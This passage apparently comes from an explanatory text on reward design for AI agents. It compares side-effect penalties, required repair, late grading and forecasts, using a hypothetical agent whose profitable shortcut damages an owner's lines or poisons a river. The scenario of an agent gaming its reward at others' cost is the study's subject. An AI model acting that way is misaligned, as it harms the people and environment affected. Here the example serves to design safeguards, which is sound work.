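If the failure caused a loss of 5 million units instead of 500, the first two numbers would grow to match and the last two would stay the same. A shortcut that gained 50 units would therefore still be worthwhile for the agent under both the side-effect penalty and the required repair. Under the required repair, though, the agent would repair the lines before leaving, so the owner would lose nothing.

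The methods rank in the reverse order for the poisoned river. Late grading and forecasts leave out the poisoning unless someone has assigned it a value. The side-effect penalty covers it without an assigned value, as long as the model of the environment includes the river. The required repair prevents the poisoning even if nobody has thought of the river, because it removes the corrosion that would cause the leak.

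Designers can also combine these methods. They could score every episode with a forecast at step 100, let a few plants run on to step 1,000, and use the results to correct the forecast. The agent would get its reward without a long wait, and a kind of failure the forecast had missed would start to count once it appeared in one of those plants.
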